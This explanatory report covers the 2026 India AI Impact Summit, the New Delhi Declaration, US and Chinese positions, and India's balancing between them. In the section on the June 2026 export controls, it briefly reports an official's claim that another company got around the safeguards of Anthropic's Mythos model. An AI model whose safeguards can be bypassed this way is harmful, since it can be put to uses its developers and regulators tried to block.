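# The India AI Impact Summit 2026 and Geopolitics: The United States, China and the Summit Series

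## What kind of meeting was the New Delhi summit, and what did governments sign?

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that the Indian government hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Delegations came from more than 100 countries. The meeting produced a short text, the New Delhi Declaration, which 90 countries have endorsed, including the United States and China. The meeting was the fourth in a series of government summits on AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France the third in Paris in February 2025. Switzerland is to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

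### A series that belongs to its hosts

These summits are not based on a treaty and have no permanent staff. The host government decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and it proposes a non-binding text that guests can choose to endorse.

The host decides whom to invite, and the summits have varied widely in size. Britain capped its summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The hosts also decided how far to include China, which was invited to the ministers' meeting but not the leaders' session at the first two summits, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

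Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, counted the series' looseness partly as a strength. Governments met regularly without first having to negotiate an institution, and in Seoul they got AI companies to promise risk management frameworks in time for the Paris summit. But the memo also warned that the series depended on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly, and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI than the first ones did. As a modest remedy, it proposed a small core team that would stay on from summit to summit and a "troika" of the past, present and next hosts. Eighteen months later, in an update under the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat.

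Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that no framework exists for tracking at one summit what became of the promises made at the previous one.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a text about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, whether deliberate or accidental. The published list of parties is the list of countries represented, including the United States and China.

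Governments agreed to two texts at the Seoul summit. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose "severe risks", for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. China is not among the 27. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that China attended in person and joined the discussions but does not explain why it is not listed, so its absence does not establish that it refused to join.

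In Paris, the United States and Britain openly refused to sign the final statement. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that supported it, including China and India. According to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Britain's government said that it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and too little on national security. The American objections are less well documented. According to CSIS, Washington reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

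The summits' names reflect a change of subject, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *From Delhi to Geneva* (Global Network Initiative, 2026) describes this as a drift "from safety, to action, to impact". The change had begun by the Seoul summit, where the South Korean president put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside safety. By the Paris summit, in CSIS's judgement, AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, although researchers still discussed it at side events.

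Between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, no government text from the series had both the United States and China behind it.

### The week in New Delhi

India planned a five-day summit and added a sixth day when the accompanying exhibition drew larger crowds than expected. On 19 February, the main day for diplomacy, Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the leaders' meeting, and French President Emmanuel Macron and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke. More than 20 heads of state and some 60 ministers attended during the week. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, led the American delegation and rejected global governance of AI. TIME described China as "all but absent" from the summit, which coincided with Chinese New Year.

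India was the first host from the Global South, the usual term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. All the earlier hosts belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. India's agenda therefore focused on who can afford AI, which languages it works in, and what it can do for development.

### What is in the declaration

The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), takes about five minutes to read. It opens with a preamble about sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity, followed by seven pillars, which India called *chakras*. Each pillar has at least one voluntary product.

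| Pillar | What comes with it |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for wider access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
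| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions, for pooling research capacity |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about AI adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for resilient and efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

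No government promises money, a deadline or a law in the declaration. The word "voluntary" appears under all seven pillars, and the endorsers only "take note" of most of the products, a phrase that signals neither approval nor disapproval in UN drafting. They go slightly further with the Trusted AI Commons and the efficiency principles, which they "recognize". *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, criticizes the declaration for having principles but no accountability mechanism. That is true, but it is also true of every earlier text in the series.

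The passage on security and trust is three sentences long. The governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI the foundation of public trust, and say that understanding "the potential security aspects" remains important. They propose industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The passage does not specify the dangers. It omits biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping human control, all of which governments had named at Bletchley Park or in Seoul.

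The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", or even "governance", though the summit series is usually considered part of AI governance. Hickok and colleagues observe that it also leaves out human rights. It does not mention the earlier summits or the next one.

### Compared with Paris

The Paris statement was hardly a strict document, so it makes a fair yardstick.

The Paris signatories put "sustainable" in their statement's title and listed making AI "sustainable for people and the planet" among their priorities. The New Delhi text drops the word but keeps a pillar on efficiency, in which governments acknowledge AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources and then discuss the advantages of cheaper systems.

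The Paris text used the word "inclusive", including in its title. The New Delhi text does not, but it keeps much of the substance of inclusion. It has a good deal about affordability, connectivity and access for countries that lack computing power, arguably more than a reader would expect from its vocabulary.

The Paris signatories tied their work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The New Delhi text does not mention the United Nations. It refers only in passing to "existing international and other initiatives", in a sentence that also mentions respect for national sovereignty.

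The Paris text already had little on risk, but its signatories wanted AI to be safe, ethical and based on human rights. In place of those terms, the New Delhi text had only "secure" and "trustworthy".

Some of this rewording happened inside India's own process. Two of the seven working groups that prepared the summit were called "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", which the declaration changed to "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that went to EU governments on 10 February, already has both new headings and is nearly identical to the final text. This doesn't prove who asked for the changes, but the words that had reportedly put Washington off in Paris were gone at least nine days before the leaders met, which removed one obstacle to an American signature.

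### Who endorsed it, and why the counts differ

Published totals run from 86 to 92. Countries kept joining after the summit, and some tallies mix countries with organisations.

On 21 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the signatories were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91. This total is sometimes wrongly given as 91 countries, but it includes the two organisations. A copy of the declaration on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade seems to date from between the two counts, since it lists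 Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Colombia joined later, and the foreign ministry's current list has 92 entries, of which 90 are countries.

The signatories include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Britain and the United States, which both declined to sign in Paris. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, is not on the list, and neither are Argentina, South Africa and Türkiye, all members of the G20 group of large economies. The text probably requires very little of its signatories, since governments at war with each other endorsed it in the same month. Still, its broad support has some value. Ministers in Seoul wrote a much more specific text, but only 27 countries backed it, and China was not one of them.

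### The companies' pledges

AI companies made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced on 19 February. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the participants, along with the Canadian company Cohere and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. The companies made two voluntary pledges. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs and productivity, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The second is to work on testing their models in under-represented languages and cultural settings, using methods they choose themselves. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for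 AI Created by All, for All*, call the language pledge the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it. The pledge meets a need in a country with as many languages as India. The New Delhi commitments differ greatly from those made in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models. TIME noted that the New Delhi commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate on those risks.

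### Was it mainly a trade fair?

Many critics saw the New Delhi summit as a trade show. It had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, and TIME described it partly as an advertisement for India's AI prowess. Hickok and colleagues liken all the summits in the series to trade shows for industrial prowess. For them, the lasting image from New Delhi was Modi holding hands with a row of mostly American technology executives, all of them men.

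France had done something similar a year earlier, when Macron used the Paris summit to present his country as Europe's AI leader and announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to CSIS. This seems to result from the format, because a government that pays for a summit but cannot expect a binding agreement from it has good reason to seek investment and publicity instead.

The Indian government had its own argument for letting the public in. Its magazine, New India Samachar (2026), presented the summit under the motto "AI for All" and proudly reported that 250,946 people took a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours. On this view, a technology that will affect everybody should not be left to a hundred invited guests at a country house. The argument has some merit. Hickok and colleagues, who helped organise a side event at the summit for more than 400 people, grant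 that India gave researchers and civil society groups from poorer countries more room than earlier hosts had, including sessions on the main programme.

On 19 February, the day of the leaders' speeches, the organisers closed the venue to the public, and civil society groups could not attend either. Even if admitted, they would have had little influence on the declaration, which was almost finished before the exhibition began.

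## Why did the United States reject global governance of AI and still sign?

On Friday 20 February, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the governments in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. A day later, the United States was on India's list of countries endorsing the New Delhi Declaration. Since early 2025 the Trump administration had objected mainly to international bodies with power over AI and to international texts about its risks, and the declaration contains neither. That this is why the United States signed is an inference, because Kratsios did not mention the declaration in his speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

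### A position built over a year

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which ranked countries in tiers for access to advanced American AI chips and put India in the second tier. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was scrapping the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department planned to ease access for partners but not for China, and in the same announcement it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models.

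Vance had already set out much of the thinking in Paris in February 2025. In his *Remarks* (2025), he promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and America the "partner of choice", and argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. He complained about European law in particular, saying that small firms face endless legal costs under the EU's privacy regulation and that some simply block European users. He still asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it.

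The AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned this into a strategy. Its international section, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with exports. The administration wanted to sell the whole AI stack, from chips to applications, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and it called failing to meet these countries' demand an "unforced error" that would send them to America's rivals. On the day the plan was released, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting. Groups of companies propose packages of hardware, models and software, and federal agencies help finance and promote those the department selects. Two weeks later, Kratsios promoted the plan to Asian and Pacific ministers in South Korea, as recorded in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC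 Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025).

In the plan, the administration also criticised international organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. It said too many of their efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct", or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. But it did not propose leaving these bodies, and told American diplomats to use their position in them to argue for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

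The administration wanted more international rules in one area, exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Under the plan, allies were to adopt American export controls, and if they sold China what American companies could not, Washington should use tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. The plan favored agreements among smaller groups of countries over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". These agreements would still create international rules for AI, so the administration seems to object largely to who writes such rules and what they are for.

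At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected any attempt by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The UN's summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, reports that the American delegate also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios shortened his rejection to "We totally reject global governance of AI", which sounds broader. But his next sentence was again about bureaucracies and centralised control, so he may not have meant anything broader.

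### What Kratsios argued in New Delhi

Kratsios's speech was partly a sales pitch, but it also contained an argument, and he addressed much of it to developing countries.

Kratsios said that governments entrench the leading companies and isolate developing countries from the AI economy when they build AI policy around safety and "speculative risks". He did not explain how, but Vance's complaint about legal costs suggests one way, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a start-up in a poor country. Kratsios also compared AI to nuclear power, whose potential to create abundance, he said, went unrealised for decades. He welcomed the summits' shift from safety to impact but thought it might be "cosmetic", because too many forums, such as the UN Global Dialogue, still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

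He also said that governance must be local because it has to serve "particular people" with particular needs. But he argued that countries that reject outside rules should not try to build everything themselves, since the AI stack is too complex for any country to be fully self-sufficient. He therefore defined AI sovereignty as owning and using "best-in-class technology" for the good of a country's own people. He said governments should buy the best components available now, while their own companies work on alternatives, and he made fairly clear that he meant American components.

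The strongest part of Kratsios's argument is that most countries cannot build a full AI stack of their own. Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, who want much more international cooperation than he does, reached the same conclusion. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) summarises their recommendation that governments map what they depend on and then diversify their suppliers, whereas Kratsios recommended one main supplier.

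His case for local governance is weaker. Countries can reasonably have different rules for AI in schools or hospitals, but if a model helps someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, the victims may live in a country that had no say in its release. The administration takes these dangers seriously at home. Its AI Action Plan told officials to test the most capable models for such risks, reasoning that adversaries would probably later match what American models can do.

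The speech was only partly anti-regulation, though people often describe it that way. Kratsios said that regulatory and other frameworks were needed to earn public trust. He wanted Congress to create a national framework that protects children, intellectual property and workers, and prevents censorship. He also favoured rules for particular sectors and uses, adapted from existing law, because companies need to know what to expect. His approach would probably still mean fewer rules than many American states want. The administration once backed a complete moratorium on state AI laws, as Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026).

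### What the delegation offered

Kratsios announced four kinds of support for countries that buy American AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) has the fullest official list.

Under the National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department is to include a partner country's leading AI companies in the export package for that country. An Indian model could then run on American chips and cloud services as part of the same deal. Kratsios said this would mean governments do not have to choose between completing their AI stack and developing a domestic industry.

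The US Tech Prosperity Corps, or Tech Corps, is a new branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme. Its volunteers are to help partner countries use AI in public services such as health and agriculture.

The financing is less clear, because Kratsios and the White House gave different lists of sources and neither gave an amount. Both listed the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and a new fund at the World Bank. Kratsios also listed the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, whereas the White House also listed the State Department and the Small Business Administration.

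The AI Agent Standards Initiative concerns AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American agency, is to help industry develop standards that make these agents secure and able to work together. Kratsios told his audience that America did not want to impose global standards. But the Action Plan had called for driving the adoption of American standards "throughout the world". If the companies with the most customers agree on a standard, other countries may end up using it even if nobody imposes it.

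### Explaining the signature

The White House did not mention the declaration in its account of the summit either. Three explanations seem plausible.

The declaration's voluntary status can only be part of the explanation, because the Paris statement was not binding either and the United States refused to sign it. The wording must also have mattered. The terms that had reportedly bothered Washington in Paris were gone, and what remained was mostly about spreading AI, which is also the aim of the American AI Exports Program. Even so, signing seems inconsistent with Kratsios's speech, in which he told governments not to join international efforts that are "purely symbolic". Many people would describe the declaration that way.

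Relations with India may also have mattered. During the summit the two governments signed an agreement bringing India into Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on supply chains, and American companies expanded their commitments to Indian AI infrastructure, according to Torres and Richards (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. A public refusal to sign the summit's text would have embarrassed the host just as these deals were being made. But Modi had also co-hosted the Paris summit, as Vance acknowledged from the stage, and the United States still did not sign there. Wanting India's goodwill probably made it easier for Washington to sign a text it found tolerable, but it is hard to believe that this would have persuaded it to sign one it disliked.

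A third reading, from Brookings, is that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even though it rejects binding rules and new governing bodies. Some later events fit this reading. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. In July a White House adviser spoke at the UN Global Dialogue, which Kratsios had criticised, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). But the United States took part in the Dialogue only at working level, and the adviser emphasised adoption, growth and liberty.

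The best evidence against a general American openness to soft cooperation is that the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, just before the summit. The report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what dangers it poses. About 100 experts guided the work, and 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States had backed the first report in 2025, but Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts of the second and then decided not to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the officials disliked the content or were just withdrawing from another international project.

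Within three weeks, the United States declined to back a scientific report on AI risk and signed a document about access and growth, though neither was binding. If Washington accepted soft cooperation in general, it should have found the report easy to back. The subject therefore seems to have mattered more than the legal form, and India's role as host seems to have been another reason to sign.

### Does buying American mean depending on Washington?

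The main objection to Kratsios's offer is that a country that builds on American AI can lose access to it if the American government changes its mind. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) raised a version of this objection soon after the plan came out. The British think tank observed that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were giving away strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government that worries about its sovereignty may find such a model more attractive than a contract with an American provider.

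By the time of the summit, the worry had grown. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported that many delegates were discussing a "growing sense of strategic fear" among middle powers such as Canada, India and the Europeans. Trump had threatened to take Greenland by force and cast doubt on NATO, and many American allies were rethinking their dependence on American technology and protection.

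Kratsios replied that American companies would build large, independent AI infrastructure in the partner country, and then "it's yours". He said that encryption would keep sensitive data under local control and that American open-source models could be trained further on local languages. Customers would also be free of "vendor-lock-in", meaning they could change suppliers later.

This is a better offer than a chatbot subscription, and it would give buyers real control over the buildings and the data. But Kratsios left out some of the exports programme's conditions. Proposals must comply with American export law, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, and under the Action Plan the deals must meet security requirements approved by the US government. Torres and Richards were more candid about who benefits, writing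 that Washington would embrace sovereign decisions to adopt the best technologies, "predominantly American", and that this would strengthen demand for American platforms.

Middle powers may not have much choice for now. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that almost all of the most advanced systems come from the United States and a few come from China, which leaves other countries with little leverage.

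### The June 2026 cutoff

Less than four months after the speech, the American government tested the objection itself.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House had abruptly called off the signing of a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives. The order lets developers volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that it explicitly rules out a mandatory licence and gives officials no instructions for the 30 days beyond identifying which models it covers.

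Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement anyway, under export law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic that its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were under export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to anybody outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it. The two have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and is for general use, while Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected users. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards, that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

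Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Late in June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick said that officials had spent the time working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give the government its future frontier models for testing before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

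The cutoff, which did not exempt allies, supports the objection for one layer of the AI stack, the models. Kratsios's promise of ownership was about infrastructure, and the order did not take away anyone's data centres or chips. A government running an open-weight model on its own machines could have carried on as before. But Anthropic runs Mythos and Fable itself, so a customer who relies on such a model loses access as soon as the company has to switch it off, and owning a data centre does little to prevent that.

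It also complicates the idea that governance should be local, because one national government decided by letter that people in every other country could not use two of the most advanced AI models. For those people, this was an outside rule they had no say in.

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, thought the decision showed that the strategy behind the exports programme was "no longer relevant" to American decision makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). That may be too strong, since the controls lasted less than three weeks and the programme continued. Kerry expects the damage to outlast the controls. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, and he recalls that President Obama made things worse abroad by assuring Americans that one surveillance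 programme did not apply to them. Europeans remained distrustful even after Washington reformed its rules. After the June cutoff, Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, spoke of "another wake-up call". Kerry also counts some 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries, though governments were already pursuing such projects out of a wish for independence well before June.

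The administration's own remedy was to offer "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. Lutnick proposed this at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, while the controls were still in force, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The offer would reassure the countries that qualify, but Washington would have to choose them, and it would again be sorting countries into tiers, a practice it had condemned when it scrapped the Biden rule a year earlier.

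## What part did China take, and how did India deal with both powers?

China sent a vice minister to New Delhi and endorsed the declaration, but otherwise kept a low profile. India used the same week to join an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. In July it stayed out of WAICO, the AI organisation that China founded in Shanghai. In September it hosted Xi Jinping at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes both countries. India seems to have leaned towards Washington on hardware and avoided choosing between the two powers on almost everything else.

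### The invitation to Beijing

In June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand on the disputed Himalayan border, and at least 24 died. By August 2025, relations had recovered enough for Modi to travel to Tianjin for a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that both countries belong to. Direct flights resumed later that year.

In December, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said that India had formally invited China to the AI summit, according to *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Zhu Rongsheng, a think tank researcher interviewed by the newspaper, thought India wanted both leading AI powers to attend so that it could raise its own standing and appear neutral. Zhu added that a severe shortage of computing power forced India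 to seek help abroad. When China accepted, India's consul general in Shanghai spoke of "growing positive momentum" in relations, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*.

### Was China "all but absent"?

Chen Jiachang, China's vice minister of science and technology, addressed the plenary on 19 February, the day before Kratsios spoke. He presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China proposed in 2023. Its main ideas are respect for national sovereignty and the development of AI as a public good under the UN, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Chen said countries must deal with AI's risks together, but he talked mostly about development. He wanted governments to carry out a UN resolution on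 helping countries build AI capacity, and he promised support for the Global South. This account of his speech comes from I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which credits it to Chen's ministry.

Chen and Kratsios were courting the same countries. Chen offered them help through the UN, and Kratsios offered them contracts with American companies.

China also helped prepare the summit. Liang Zheng, a vice dean of the Tsinghua institute, sat in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. The declaration's passage on those themes, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, favours affordable AI. That suits Chinese developers, who compete largely on price, but it suits India just as well and so does not prove Chinese influence.

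Perrigo's description of China in TIME as "all but absent" was therefore wrong about the diplomacy but roughly right about the impression China made. A year earlier, Beijing had sent Zhang Guoqing, one of its four vice premiers, to the Paris summit. He ranks well above the vice minister it sent to India. The Chinese participants NDTV expected were from research institutes and universities, and none were from DeepSeek or Alibaba, the best-known Chinese developers. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all gave speeches.

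Chinese New Year fell on the second day of the summit, which probably explains much of the thin Chinese turnout. There are other reasons not to read it as a snub. Beijing had also sent a vice minister of science and technology to Bletchley Park, so the higher-ranking delegate it sent to Paris may have been the exception. Washington lowered the rank of its delegation's leader too, from Vance in Paris to Kratsios in New Delhi, although NDTV expected three under secretaries to come with him. Xi came to New Delhi in September for the BRICS summit, his first visit to India in seven years.

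### India's "third way"

Modi's government did not want other countries to see AI as a race between two powers. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thought India rejected this idea more confidently than any other country, as Jett and Perlo report in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026). He said Indians are proud of offering "a third way" between China's open-source AI and the closed models of American companies.

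The third way is mainly about using AI. India already runs digital identity and payment systems for more than a billion people, and Mökander rated them above those of most rich countries. If cheap AI tools can reach people through such systems, a country can benefit from AI without training frontier models. In his speech, Modi praised Indian products designed for farming, people with disabilities and speakers of many languages. Most developing countries cannot afford to train frontier models either, so this approach gives India a reasonable basis for claiming to speak for the Global South.

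But India also wants to build its own AI. Its government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, which is worth more than $1 billion, according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026). The mission offers Indian developers low-cost computing power, and Indian companies have trained several models of their own. During the summit, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan drew a backlash by saying that America's allies should treat the American AI stack as their "bedrock". His critics replied that India needed its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications, to avoid depending on the United States. An Indian university weakened their case by presenting a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree as its own work, and it reportedly had to leave the exhibition.

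### What India signed with the United States

India joined Pax Silica on 20 February, the day of Kratsios's speech. The US State Department had launched the coalition in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from critical mineral mines to chip factories and data centres.

Members sign a non-binding declaration that encourages cooperation on these supply chains and promises "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. Indian media mostly treated Pax Silica as a semiconductor club, but Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, counted seven mentions of artificial intelligence in the declaration and only one of semiconductors. Bhandari, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie India, sees the coalition as part of a US effort to spread the American AI stack and contain Chinese technology.

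Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were members before India. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany, Chile and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June, bringing the total to 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues. Other counts differ, probably because some participants have not signed the declaration. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than 12 countries took part in the June summit as affiliates.

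India was not part of the December launch and was added later. Some Indians had worried that their country had missed its chance to shape chip supply chains. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said that the United States would invite India.

India and the United States also signed a bilateral addendum, the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership. According to the Indian foreign ministry's summary in Gulf Today, an Emirati newspaper, the two governments want to promote "pro-innovation" regulation, strengthen the physical parts of the AI stack and advance free enterprise. They plan to explore joint research, help companies invest in data centres and cooperate on access to computing power and advanced processors.

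The processors probably mattered most to India. Under the scrapped AI Diffusion Rule, it would have needed licences for advanced American chips, and Bhandari notes that Pax Silica has no such requirement "yet". In return, India endorsed a position on regulation close to the American one. The partnership may also have been a model for the statement that 35 countries signed in June, since the two have the same name.

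The signing was part of a wider repair of relations after months of dispute over American tariffs. The two governments also reached an interim trade deal that February. Bhandari points to its rules of origin, which determine when a product counts as Indian and so make it harder to ship Chinese goods to America under an Indian label. The parties "will" set such rules under this deal, whereas Washington's other deals give them the right to do so. Bhandari thinks this should help India prove that it is a trustworthy partner.

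India's gains from Pax Silica so far are harder to identify. Subimal Bhattacharjee, an Indian technology policy adviser, told Arab News that membership brings better access to chips and minerals and a "seat at the table". Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, pointed out that India also has something to offer, with around 20 percent of the world's chip designers. But the coalition has little money. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a platform to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, with a pilot in Panama.

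### BRICS and the Shanghai organisation

India chaired BRICS in 2026, and the group's position on AI differed considerably from Washington's. In July 2025 its leaders had signed a separate declaration on the global governance of AI, as D'Auria reported for the website of Brazil's chairmanship. India had therefore already endorsed global governance of AI, which Kratsios rejected in New Delhi.

At their summit in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, the BRICS leaders covered AI in a general declaration. They recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to People's Daily's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). They also called for international cooperation to make AI accessible, safe, secure, inclusive and reliable, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China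 competes with U.S.*, which summarises a Japan Times report. Safety and inclusiveness were among the theme names dropped from the AI summit's declaration in February. India presided over both texts, so it apparently did not object to these words itself and left them out in February to win wider agreement.

Xi used the BRICS summit to promote Chinese AI. He proposed an open-source AI community for the group, with joint work on large language models and training programmes, as Raj reports in *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (2026). He also invited members to join WAICO. The leaders' declaration did not explicitly endorse his plan, but this is weak evidence that India, as chair, resisted it, because the leaders adopted the declaration on Saturday and Xi presented the plan on Sunday. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) treated the proposal as a reminder of why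 India prefers a third way.

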